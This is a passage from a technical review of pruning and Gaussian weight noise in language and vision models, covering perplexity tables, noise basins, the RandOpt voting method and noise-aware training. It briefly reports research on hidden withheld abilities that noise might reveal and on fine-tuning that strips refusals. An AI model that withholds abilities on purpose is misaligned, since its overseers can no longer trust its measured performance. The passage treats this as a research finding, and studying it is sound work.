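Here W is the layer's original weight matrix and X contains the layer's inputs over a sample of text. The Hessian for this problem is proportional to XXᵀ, which depends only on the inputs and is far smaller than the Hessian of the full network.

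When SparseGPT deletes a weight, it adjusts other weights to compensate, which reduces the error if their inputs are correlated. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.5 and 1, and their inputs each have a mean of zero and a norm of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Deleting the first weight causes a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. Raising the second weight from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 reduces the squared error to 0.09. If the inputs were uncorrelated, adjusting the second weight would not reduce the error.

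Doing this exactly would be too slow for a large model, because each unit loses a different set of weights and would need its own inverse of the matrix XXᵀ. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the inputs in a fixed order. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights on later inputs, so all the units in a layer can share one sequence of inverses. It chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 inputs, taking the earlier adjustments into account. The compensation is less complete than in the exact method, but pruning a model with 175 billion weights takes only about four hours on one graphics processor.

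Wanda took 0.54 seconds to calculate its scores for LLaMA-7B, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Wanda also needs less data. With only one passage of text, perplexity at 50% sparsity stayed below 7.7 with Wanda but rose to 10.22 with SparseGPT.

### Results for language models

These are 2023 results for deleting half the weights without retraining, measured as perplexity on WikiText. The last row comes from Frantar and Alistarh, and the others from Sun and colleagues.

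| Model | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.59 | about 300,000 | 11.27 | 11.02 |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | about 43,000 | – | 8.21 |

Magnitude pruning worked poorly on the LLaMA models and severely damaged the other two. Pythia-12B had a perplexity of 128 after losing only 10% of its weights. According to Frantar and Alistarh, magnitude pruning could remove at most 10% of OPT-175B's weights before causing serious damage, but it could remove 30% from BLOOM-176B, which is almost the same size.

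Model size doesn't explain these differences. Larger LLaMA models were damaged less by magnitude pruning, but larger OPT models generally failed sooner. Very large activations cannot be the whole explanation either. They appear mainly in models with more than six billion weights, but magnitude pruning at 50% also raised the perplexity of the much smaller OPT-125M from 27.66 to 193.

Adjusting the remaining weights made almost no difference at 50% sparsity when the pruned weights were well chosen. Adding such adjustments to Wanda left LLaMA-7B's perplexity at 7.26 or made it slightly worse. At 70% sparsity, they reduced perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, still far above the intact model's 5.68.

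Ordinary hardware can't easily use scattered zeros to run faster. Some graphics processors can compute faster when the zeros follow a regular pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. This pattern made the main matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B about 1.6 times faster. It is stricter than plain 50% sparsity because even when three weights in a group are important, one of them must be removed. Pruning LLaMA-7B to this pattern raised its perplexity to 42.13 with magnitude pruning, 11.53 with Wanda and 11.00 with SparseGPT.

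Later methods have somewhat extended the usable range of one-shot pruning. Randrianantenaina and colleagues compared several of them on LLaMA-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 5.47 in their test before pruning. ALPS (2024), like SparseGPT, is designed to preserve each layer's outputs, but it optimises which weights to keep and their new values together.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | ALPS |
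|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 50,000 | 77.1 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| 80% | about 110,000 | 2,226 | 119 | 48.2 |
| 90% | about 48,000 | 6,477 | 1,369 | 232 |

LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000. The magnitude-pruned models all had higher perplexities than that. The apparent improvement from 80% to 90% sparsity is not meaningful, because the model no longer works at either level.

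Methods published in 2025 and 2026 model how pruning changes the inputs to later layers, or more closely approximate the best set of weights to delete. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the gains from such refinements as steady but modest. It puts the limit for one-shot methods that work layer by layer at roughly 70% sparsity. This limit also applies to larger models. At 90% sparsity, SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 246 on DeepSeek-67B and 268 on LLaMA-2-70B.

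The methods that work at 90% adjust the weights using the loss of the whole model. The best of them reached 20.98 on LLaMA-2-7B, but it used 32,768 passages of training text, while the one-shot methods used 128. The comparison shows how much damage further training can repair, but it is little help in measuring the damage from the deletion itself.

### The flat stretch and the drop

Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, define a model's "essential sparsity" on a task as the share of its weights that can be deleted, smallest first, before performance falls more than 1% below the intact model's. They found that it was about 30% to 50% for several language and vision transformers.

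The turning point depended on the task and the model, and a larger model did not necessarily tolerate more pruning. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-base reached the turning point at about 60% sparsity, while OPT-1.3B, which has roughly ten times as many weights, reached it at about 40%. Performance dropped more sharply in vision models than in language models.

Most of these curves measure performance after fine-tuning, not the immediate damage from pruning. Jaiswal and colleagues chose which weights to delete without training, but then fine-tuned the pruned model on each task before testing it. This probably explains why OPT-1.3B could lose 40% of its weights in their tests, while Frantar and Alistarh found that deleting 50% without fine-tuning raised the same model's perplexity from 14.62 to about 17,000.

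Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, was the only model they tested without fine-tuning. On MMLU, it too could lose a large share of its weights with little loss of accuracy. However, MMLU is multiple-choice, so it is a lenient test of the damage from pruning.

The definition of essential sparsity also doesn't require a sharp drop. A curve that fell in a straight line would still have an essential sparsity, at the point where it crossed the 1% limit. Evidence for a sharp drop has to come from the shape of the curve beyond that point.

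Some image classifiers do lose accuracy abruptly as sparsity increases. Avendaño Muñoz and colleagues pruned VGG19 with a global threshold and no retraining. At 88% sparsity, it kept over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy fell to 40.8% at 91% sparsity and 12.7% at 95%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The cube law predicts a less steep change in loss, so something else must cause the sudden drop, such as the effect of one damaged layer on the next or the fact that accuracy changes only when the network's top answers change.

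The sparsity at which accuracy collapses can change, even for one trained network. Avendaño Muñoz and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise (σ = 0.005) to the weights of ResNet18 before pruning 90% of them. Accuracy after pruning was 29.0% without the noise and a median of 80.9% across five noisy copies. This was their most favourable case. The same treatment raised VGG19's accuracy only from 12.7% to 19.3% at 95% sparsity, and it slightly lowered ResNet18's average accuracy at 60% sparsity.

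They traced part of the benefit to the network's activations, which vary far more after heavy pruning than in the intact network. Adding noise reduced this extra variation. In ResNet18, noise helped only when it was applied both to the weights and to the choice of which ones to delete. So a collapse at 90% sparsity doesn't prove that the network needed more than 10% of its weights.

*Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) found cliffs across different architectures, pruning schedules and patterns of zeros. The vision transformer it tested collapsed at about 60% sparsity, which was lower than for the convolutional networks, and the collapse spanned a narrower range of sparsity. Beyond the cliff, the changes inside the networks were concentrated in a few places. This suggests that the failure of a few critical components causes the collapse, rather than damage spread evenly through the network,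 although the collapse may not have started where the changes were largest.

In models that write text, collapse often takes the form of repetition. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) describes outputs from pruned copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons in writing before answering. At 70% sparsity, the model repeated a passage of several sentences, and at 80% it repeated one simple sentence. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports a similar failure in mathematics and coding models that had lost whole neurons, the units in a transformer's non-attention layers. Scores fell slowly at first, then more steeply once 15% to 20% of the neurons were gone. Around the same point, the models increasingly failed to end their answers properly.

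### A circuit that pruning reversed

Scores alone can't show how pruning changes the computation inside a model. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. A circuit is a group of components that together perform one task, and earlier researchers had already mapped this one in detail.

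The task is to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed whole heads or whole neurons, either at random or in order of weight norm, smallest first. They ranked heads by the norm of their query weights, which help determine where a head attends, and neurons by the norm of their incoming weights. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% without retraining, then measured perplexity on simple stories and accuracy on 300 name sentences. They also tested a second circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

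The logit difference in the table measures how much more probability the model gives the right name than the wrong one, averaged on a logarithmic scale. A negative value means the model gives the wrong name more probability on average.

| Removed | Share | Perplexity | Name accuracy | Name logit difference | Year accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 11.5 | 94.8% | 2.94 | 94.0% |
| Smallest heads | 30% | 23.4 | 51.4% | 0.20 | 66.1% |
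| Smallest heads | 50% | 41.2 | 45.7% | −0.20 | 53.5% |
| Smallest heads | 70% | 83.8 | 47.9% | −0.11 | 17.7% |
| Random heads | 30% | 140.1 | 36.4% | −0.71 | 49.9% |
| Random heads | 50% | 140.7 | 31.0% | −0.59 | 1.0% |
| Random heads | 70% | 538.4 | 41.6% | −0.24 | 8.2% |
| Smallest neurons | 30% | 74.6 | 17.7% | −2.48 | 0.2% |
| Smallest neurons | 50% | 262.3 | 33.7% | −1.32 | 0.0% |
| Smallest neurons | 70% | 18,934 | 42.2% | −0.69 | 0.0% |
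| Random neurons | 30% | 102.1 | 35.6% | −0.90 | 33.8% |
| Random neurons | 50% | 300.5 | 38.2% | −0.50 | 0.0% |
| Random neurons | 70% | 1,126 | 47.9% | −0.04 | 0.0% |

Pruning the smallest heads destroyed the name circuit by removing the circuit's own heads. With 30% of heads pruned, 10 of the circuit's 26 were gone. With 50% pruned, the name movers were gone too, and the model chose between the two names at close to chance.

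Removing the smallest 30% of neurons made the model choose the wrong name more than four times out of five, even though all 26 heads were still there. The name movers added 3.58 to the logit difference in the intact model but subtracted 1.10 in the pruned one. They still copied names, but the wrong ones. One gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right one. As more neurons were removed, this preference for the wrong name faded and accuracy rose towards 50%, although the model as a whole got much worse.

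Perplexity did not reveal the reversal. It was 74.6 for this model and 140.1 for the one that had lost 30% of its heads at random, so the reversed model looked less damaged. Checking that the circuit's heads were still present would not have revealed the reversal either. It was visible in accuracy on the name task, which was 17.7%, the lowest figure in that column and far below chance. An average over ordinary text can hide the loss of a specific ability, so the ability in question should be tested directly.

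Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the heads relied on the missing neurons for information about names and positions. That is plausible, but their explanation refers to losing the largest neurons, while their stated method removes the smallest. If they did remove the smallest, the result shows that neurons with small incoming weights can still be important, as Wanda showed for individual weights.

The year task gave a different result because its circuit depends mainly on neurons. Removing the smallest 30% of neurons left almost no correct answers, while removing the smallest 30% of heads left accuracy at 66.1%. Which parts can be pruned therefore depends on the task.

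Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested one small model on two artificial tasks with a single random seed, so each random result comes from one draw. Removing 30% of GPT-2's neurons deletes about twice as many weights as removing 30% of its heads, so the same percentage doesn't mean the same amount of damage. They removed whole components, so their results don't show whether deleting the smallest individual weights can reverse a circuit in the same way.

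## Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise changes every weight, including the largest ones, which magnitude pruning leaves alone. The amount of noise that reaches a unit depends on σ and the size of the unit's inputs, but not on its weights. Large language models can tolerate a little of this noise with almost no change in benchmark scores, but they fail quickly as it grows. Some noisy copies score better than the original model.

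### From one unit to the whole network

Noise adds Σδᵢxᵢ to a unit's total. The draws are independent, so this addition has

mean 0 and variance σ²‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. Dividing the noise's standard deviation by the size of the original total gives

σ‖x‖ / |w·x| = σ / (‖w‖ |cos θ|)

where θ is the angle between the weights and the inputs. The size of the inputs cancels, so what matters is how long the weight vector is and how well it lines up with the input.

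Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so ‖x‖ is 64 and ‖w‖ is about 1.28. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to each weight adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.064 to the unit's weighted sum. If the weights are unrelated to the input, the sum is typically about 1.28, and the noise is 5% of it. The sum rises to about 82 if the weights line up perfectly with the input, which makes the noise less than 0.1% of it. Noise therefore has a much smaller relative effect on units that respond strongly to a pattern than on units whose contributions mostly cancel.

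The next layer receives the correct activations h plus an error e, and has noise ε of its own. Its totals are

(W + ε)(h + e) = Wh + We + εh + εe

The term We is the old error after passing through the trained weights, εh is new noise, and εe is negligible while ε and e are both small. If each layer adds noise equal to 5% of its signal, and the trained weights neither amplify nor shrink old errors relative to the signal, the variances add, so after 32 layers the error is 5% × √32, or about 28% of the signal. At σ = 0.01 the same calculation gives an error nearly three times as large as the signal. Real layers amplify some errors and suppress others, so these figures are only rough estimates.

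Most language models normalise the activations before each block of layers, usually by dividing them by their root-mean-square size. This keeps ‖x‖ constant, so noise cannot grow just because earlier noise enlarged the activations. If independent noise is r times as large as the signal, normalisation shrinks both by a factor of √(1 + r²), so the ratio between them doesn't change. The signal keeps 96% of its size when r is 0.28 but only 34% when r is 2.8.

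A noisy network also makes related errors on different inputs, because δ stays fixed throughout the test. If μ is the average input, the noise adds δ·μ to a unit's weighted sum, which is the same for every input, plus δ·(x − μ), which varies. When μ is large compared with the variation around it, much of the noise acts like a random constant added to the unit's bias. This matters for the noisy copies that perform better than the original.

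### A flat basin, then a collapse

Chen and colleagues added noise to the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with eight billion weights. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval and the refusal of harmful requests with AdvBench. In all three models, each score stayed nearly constant up to some noise level and then collapsed. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. The raw coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B, along one random direction, were:

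| σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Coding had a narrower basin than general knowledge in both Qwen and Llama. The basin for refusing harmful requests was about as wide as the one for general knowledge in those two models, but much narrower in Mistral. Easier tests generally had wider basins than harder ones. Three models that also process images had the same kind of basins. Their widest basin was for reading text in pictures, and those for interpreting charts and refusing harmful requests were narrower.

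Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a broad basin for basic abilities, and that later training creates narrower ones for safety, mathematics and coding. The differences in width fit this account but don't establish it. All the models compared had already been through the later training, and coding might be fragile because one wrong character can break a program.

Basins also grew with model size. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest (0.5 billion weights) had a smooth curve with no clear flat part, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Larger models usually have wider layers, and a unit with more inputs receives more noise at the same σ, so the noise scale doesn't by itself explain their greater tolerance.

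The absolute widths are less certain than the shapes. The bound for Qwen2.5-7B puts over 90% of directions in a perfectly flat basin on AdvBench at σ = 0.01, yet the coding score was already zero at σ = 0.006. Both could be true if refusals survive noise that destroys coding. But Chen and colleagues also give two noise levels, 0.003 and 0.03, for a single calculation about the same model's refusals. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than any particular value of σ.

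### Does pass/fail scoring create the basin?

A score that marks each answer right or wrong can stay flat even while the underlying probabilities change steadily. A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and picks the token with the highest logit if it isn't sampling at random. Suppose the best token leads the runner-up by 2, and noise shifts each of the two logits independently with standard deviation s. The order flips only if the noise in the difference, which has standard deviation s√2, exceeds 2. For an answer of 200 such tokens, treating each token as independent, the chances are:

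| Noise in each logit, s | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one token changes | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Chance that all 200 stay the same | 96% | 63% | 1% |

The share of unchanged answers falls from nearly all to almost none while the noise less than doubles. A flat stretch followed by a collapse can therefore occur without any special geometry in the loss.

Chen and colleagues found smooth curves with likelihood-based benchmarks, which supports this objection. They also use this difference in scoring to explain why Peng and colleagues, who used likelihood in earlier work in 2024, found a gradual decline.

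A smooth curve can still bend sharply. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights and measured its average loss under noise. The second-order approximation predicts a rise proportional to σ², and a factor of 800 fits the smallest noise levels:

| σ | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rise in loss | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 3.03 |
| 800σ² | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

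The fit implies a Hessian trace of about 1,600. By σ = 0.03 the loss has risen more than four times as much as the formula predicts, so the damage accelerates even when no pass/fail threshold is applied. But the curve is never perfectly flat, and no point on it marks the end of the basin.

To answer the objection, Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies of it (σ = 0.01) for a plan to hack a government database. All nine copies refused, though their wording varied, and one offered cybersecurity advice instead. The researchers take this as evidence that meaning stays stable even when the wording changes.

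The test rules out the simple explanation that the noise was too weak to change any token. It doesn't rule out a threshold at the level of whole answers, because many different texts can count as refusing or complying. It also covers only one prompt. The absence of a basin in the smallest Qwen model is better evidence, since the scoring was the same for every size, but that too has an ordinary explanation. If larger models are more confident in their answers, their leading tokens have larger margins, and it takes more noise to overturn them.

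The basins are still useful to someone who needs a model to solve problems or refuse requests, because the flat stretch shows how much weight noise the model can tolerate and still do so. The flat stretch is not evidence that the loss itself is flat.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003 to seven billion weights produces a total change of length 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251. Most of that length is harmless because it lies in directions that barely affect the output. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction by repeatedly adjusting the change to raise the loss while keeping its length fixed. Along that direction, every score in all three models fell to its lowest level at the smallest step they tested. Random noise doesn't reveal this weakness because, with seven billion weights, typically only about 1/80,000 of its length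 lies along the worst direction.

Fine-tuning isn't random, and how much damage its direction does depends on the data. Chen and colleagues took the change in Qwen2.5-7B's weights from three kinds of fine-tuning, rescaled each to the length of the random noise, and moved the weights along it:

- The change to Qwen's official long-context version behaved much like random noise and had a similar basin for safety.
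- The change from training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, had a narrower and steeper basin.
- The change from ten steps of training on harmful answers destroyed the model's refusals quickly, but left general knowledge, mathematics and coding intact.

They found a similar split with data from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The model lost its refusals quickly along the gradient from insecure code, but not along the gradient from secure code. The basin for general knowledge was similarly wide along both gradients.

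These curves test directions rather than actual fine-tuning, which often moves the weights much less. All the lengths below except the noise length are from Chen and colleagues.

| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful answers, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version | 152 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.003 | 251 |
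| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version trained on DeepSeek's outputs | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that models which tolerate noise better also tend to lose less in fine-tuning. They also make the stronger argument that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and should therefore do less harm. But fine-tuning improves performance on its own data, and nothing in it preserves performance on other data. Their GPT-2 results also go against the stronger claim if weight changes of equal length are compared. Noise of σ = 0.01 raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.13, while fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, raised the loss on the original training text to 4.90 after moving the weights only a hundredth as far.

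There is a mathematical guarantee that covers every direction, but it is very loose. Let p be the average score, between 0 and 1, of noisy copies of the original model. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, the average score of noisy copies of the fine-tuned model is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below t. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of just 0.0038. Even the shortest change in the table is about 18 times longer. The bound has to allow for the worst direction, so it ignores the fact that most directions are safe.

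### Noisy copies that improve on the original

Within a basin, noise changes individual answers even if the average score hardly moves. Some wrong answers become right, so some noisy copies should score higher than the original. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, each with different Gaussian noise at σ = 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
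2. Score every copy on 200 training examples from the task.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Answer each test question by majority vote among those 50.

RandOpt never computes a gradient, and the copies can all run at the same time. The results below compare it with the unmodified models, a majority vote among random samples from the unmodified model, and GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and in USPTO the model has to identify the type of a chemical reaction.

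| Model and task | Unmodified | Voting alone | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 25.6% | 10.0% | 63.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 60.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, USPTO | 27.2% | 30.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it took a vote among 50 copies' answers to each question, while models trained with GRPO answered once. Voting also improved the models trained by reinforcement learning. But Gan and Isola recovered most of RandOpt's gain in a single network by training it on the 50 copies' answers. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way scored 84.3% on GSM8K.

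They explain the gains by arguing that better versions are rare near a small model's trained weights, while a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. The share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. Copies that did better on one task often did worse on others, and this specialisation also increased with model size.

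If noise turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right equally often, about half of all copies would match or beat the original without any of them being an expert. Shares of around 60% are therefore limited evidence of experts. The share of copies that beat the original by a clear margin, such as 5%, also grew with model size, which is stronger evidence.

Pretraining seems essential. RandOpt achieved almost nothing with untrained networks and failed with GPT-2. Gan and Isola found the same pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When they trained it on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, its noisy copies continued a curve in many different ways, and some continued a straight line better than the original did. Without pretraining, none of the copies came close to the correct continuation. When they trained the network on lines alone, it was already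 nearly perfect, so noise could hardly improve it.

Part of the benefit came from correcting the format of answers. RandOpt scored 86.7% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from questions where the original model had the right number in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had answered wrongly. A large part of the improvement from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

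Noise might also reveal abilities that a model has been trained to withhold, as Tice and colleagues argued in 2025. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their own results, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose published data and methods include no such training.

### The same gains without weight noise

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains and tested how much of the noise was necessary. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct rose from 66.6% to 90.8% with noise in all its weights. Noise in any single block of layers produced much of that gain, and noise in any single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it.

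They then left the weights unchanged and made each "copy" by adding to every token's logit its own fixed random number. One copy might slightly favour the word "therefore" and slightly avoid "but", on every question and at every step. Selection and voting worked as before. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 votes in every method. OlympiadBench contains harder mathematics problems, and MBPP tests programming.

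| Task | Unmodified | Noise in all weights | Random logit shifts | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

The logit shifts did this with 1,000 candidates, while the weight noise used 5,000. With equal numbers of candidates, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three. Part of the logit shifts' gain on USPTO came from choosing the most common reaction type more often, so that gain is weak evidence of skill at chemistry.

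The last column is a serious problem for the idea of hidden experts. Voting alone, without weight noise or selection, did about as well on several tasks. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting on Countdown, but Dufour and colleagues got 92.1% with the same model at a fixed, moderate level of sampling randomness. Selection mattered more for weaker models, since a vote among mostly unreliable answers doesn't help much.

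Dufour and colleagues show that small weight changes act mainly through the shifts they cause in the logits, which helps explain why a constant logit shift works as well as noise in billions of weights. The split into δ·μ and δ·(x − μ) suggests why some of those shifts would be nearly constant. In the last layer, the δ·μ term multiplies the noise by the average activation, giving each token a fixed random advantage or disadvantage. Dufour and colleagues claim only that the gains can occur without useful structure in the surrounding weights, not that such structure is absent.

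Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, reached the related conclusion that a model already has most of the ability it needs for a task, and that adding a fixed vector to each layer's activations is enough to bring it out. They trained one vector per layer and used the same vectors for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, reached the same average accuracy but needed about 200 times as many trainable parameters in one of the models.

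They also repeated the random search on a smaller scale. They made 300 noisy copies of each model, selected the best 20 on one set of questions, and counted how many still beat the original on a separate set. On GSM8K, an average of four of the 20 did (a share of 0.20), and six of the 18 models had none. Most of the selected copies had therefore scored well by luck. This doesn't contradict the gains from RandOpt, because a vote can beat the original even when few of the voting copies do.

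Random search was less successful on nine other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or applying a letter cipher. Gröger and colleagues had measured how far they could scale or rotate the trained vectors before losing half of the benefit. The search found no experts in the quarter of cases that tolerated the least change, and at least one in 17% of cases in the quarter that tolerated the most. They conclude that noise produces an expert when it happens to land in the region where a behaviour appears, so wider regions produce more experts.

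That can't be the whole explanation. The typical region extended only about 50° from the trained vector, while the angle between a random vector with thousands of entries and any given vector is almost always within a degree or two of 90°. For random weight noise to fall within that region often, the network would have to turn it into changes along a small number of useful directions. A copy also counts as an expert if it improves at all, which is easier than reaching half of the trained benefit.

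### Imitating aphasia

Researchers still use weight noise to imitate brain damage, as psychologists did in the 1980s. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares a damaged model with 88 people whose strokes left them with aphasia, a loss of language. The patients and the model named the objects in the same 175 pictures. The model, LLaVA 1.6, answers questions about images and has 13 billion weights in its language part.

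Yang and colleagues added noise to a chosen share of the units in one layer at a time, replacing each affected weight w with w(1 + N(0, σ²)), so the noise was proportional to the weight. The noise was very strong, with σ between 1.1 and 2.0. A weight changes sign when the random draw is below −1, and this happens to 18% of the affected weights at σ = 1.1 and 31% at σ = 2.0. The mildest settings cut the share of correct names by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the harshest left 10% to 25% correct. The team preferred noise to deleting weights because they could increase it gradually.

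They predicted that the model would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients do, because it selects words by meaning. They expected its sound-related errors to fall on different pictures, because it builds words from common letter sequences and has no stage that assembles sounds. To test this, they sorted all responses into eight categories and checked whether the pictures that drew a given type of response from patients also drew it from the model.

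The rank correlations were between 0.32 and 0.50 in six categories, including correct names, errors of meaning such as "dog" for a cat, and failures to answer. They were 0.11 for words that only sound like the target, such as "mat" for a cat, and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to it, and neither was statistically significant. Results from one half of the 50 noise draws matched those from the other half almost perfectly, so the pattern didn't depend on a few unusual draws.

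The two failures occurred where Yang and colleagues expected them, but the support for the theory is weaker than it seems. They made no firm prediction for two of the six matching categories, and one of those two, made-up words that resemble the target, is also defined by sound. The correlations imply that patients and model share about 10% to 25% of the variation between pictures. Some of that shared variation could come from rare words or ambiguous drawings, which are hard for anyone to name, rather than from a shared way of choosing words.

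### Training under noise

Training can make a network more tolerant of weight noise. The simplest method is to add random noise to the weights at each training step, calculate the gradient with the noisy weights, and apply the update to the clean ones. This trains the network to have a low average loss in the area around its weights. Engineers usually match the training noise to the noise they expect on the chip that will run the network.

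Jacobson and colleagues found that stronger training noise works better. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The table gives the network's average test accuracy for different amounts of noise in training (rows) and testing (columns).

| Training noise | Test noise 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
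| 0.03 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

For every nonzero level of test noise, the best training noise was higher than the test noise. The advantage of training with more noise was too small to matter at a test noise of 0.02 but clear at 0.07. The higher training noise lowered accuracy without test noise by about two percentage points.

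A theoretical bound helps to explain this. Under noise, the loss on new data is at most the training loss at the training noise level σ plus a penalty that grows with ‖w‖²/σ². Stronger training noise raises the training loss but lowers the penalty, so the total can be lowest when the training noise is stronger than the expected test noise. An experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of images, fits this account. The network with the strongest training noise had the highest training loss, yet it was the most accurate on new images at every noise level.

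Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to tolerate weight changes in the worst direction rather than the average one. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM gave higher accuracy than any level of random training noise when the test noise was small, but did worse when the test noise was large.

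The best ρ was the same at every noise level, although one would expect stronger test noise to require a larger ρ. With the largest ρ, 0.8, SAM did no better than ordinary training. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. The loss landscape is uneven, so a large step can take the weights to a place where the loss is high but the gradient is almost zero, and training then makes little progress. Random noise causes the same problem to a lesser degree, presumably because a random step rarely points in the steepest direction. Starting with small perturbations and increasing them during training improved both methods.

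Chen and colleagues compared similar methods in pretraining their small GPT-2. They also tried continuous dropout, which multiplies the activations by random factors instead of adding noise to the weights. These are the average losses under increasing weight noise, for the strongest SAM and dropout settings they tried:

| Training method | σ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
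| SAM | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 5.01 |
| Continuous dropout | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| Gaussian weight noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

Training with weight noise again worked best when the test noise was strong, and SAM needed twice as much computation per step. SAM had no real advantage at low noise here, so its lead in the image classifier may not carry over to language models. Continuous dropout was almost as stable as weight noise but started from a noticeably higher loss.

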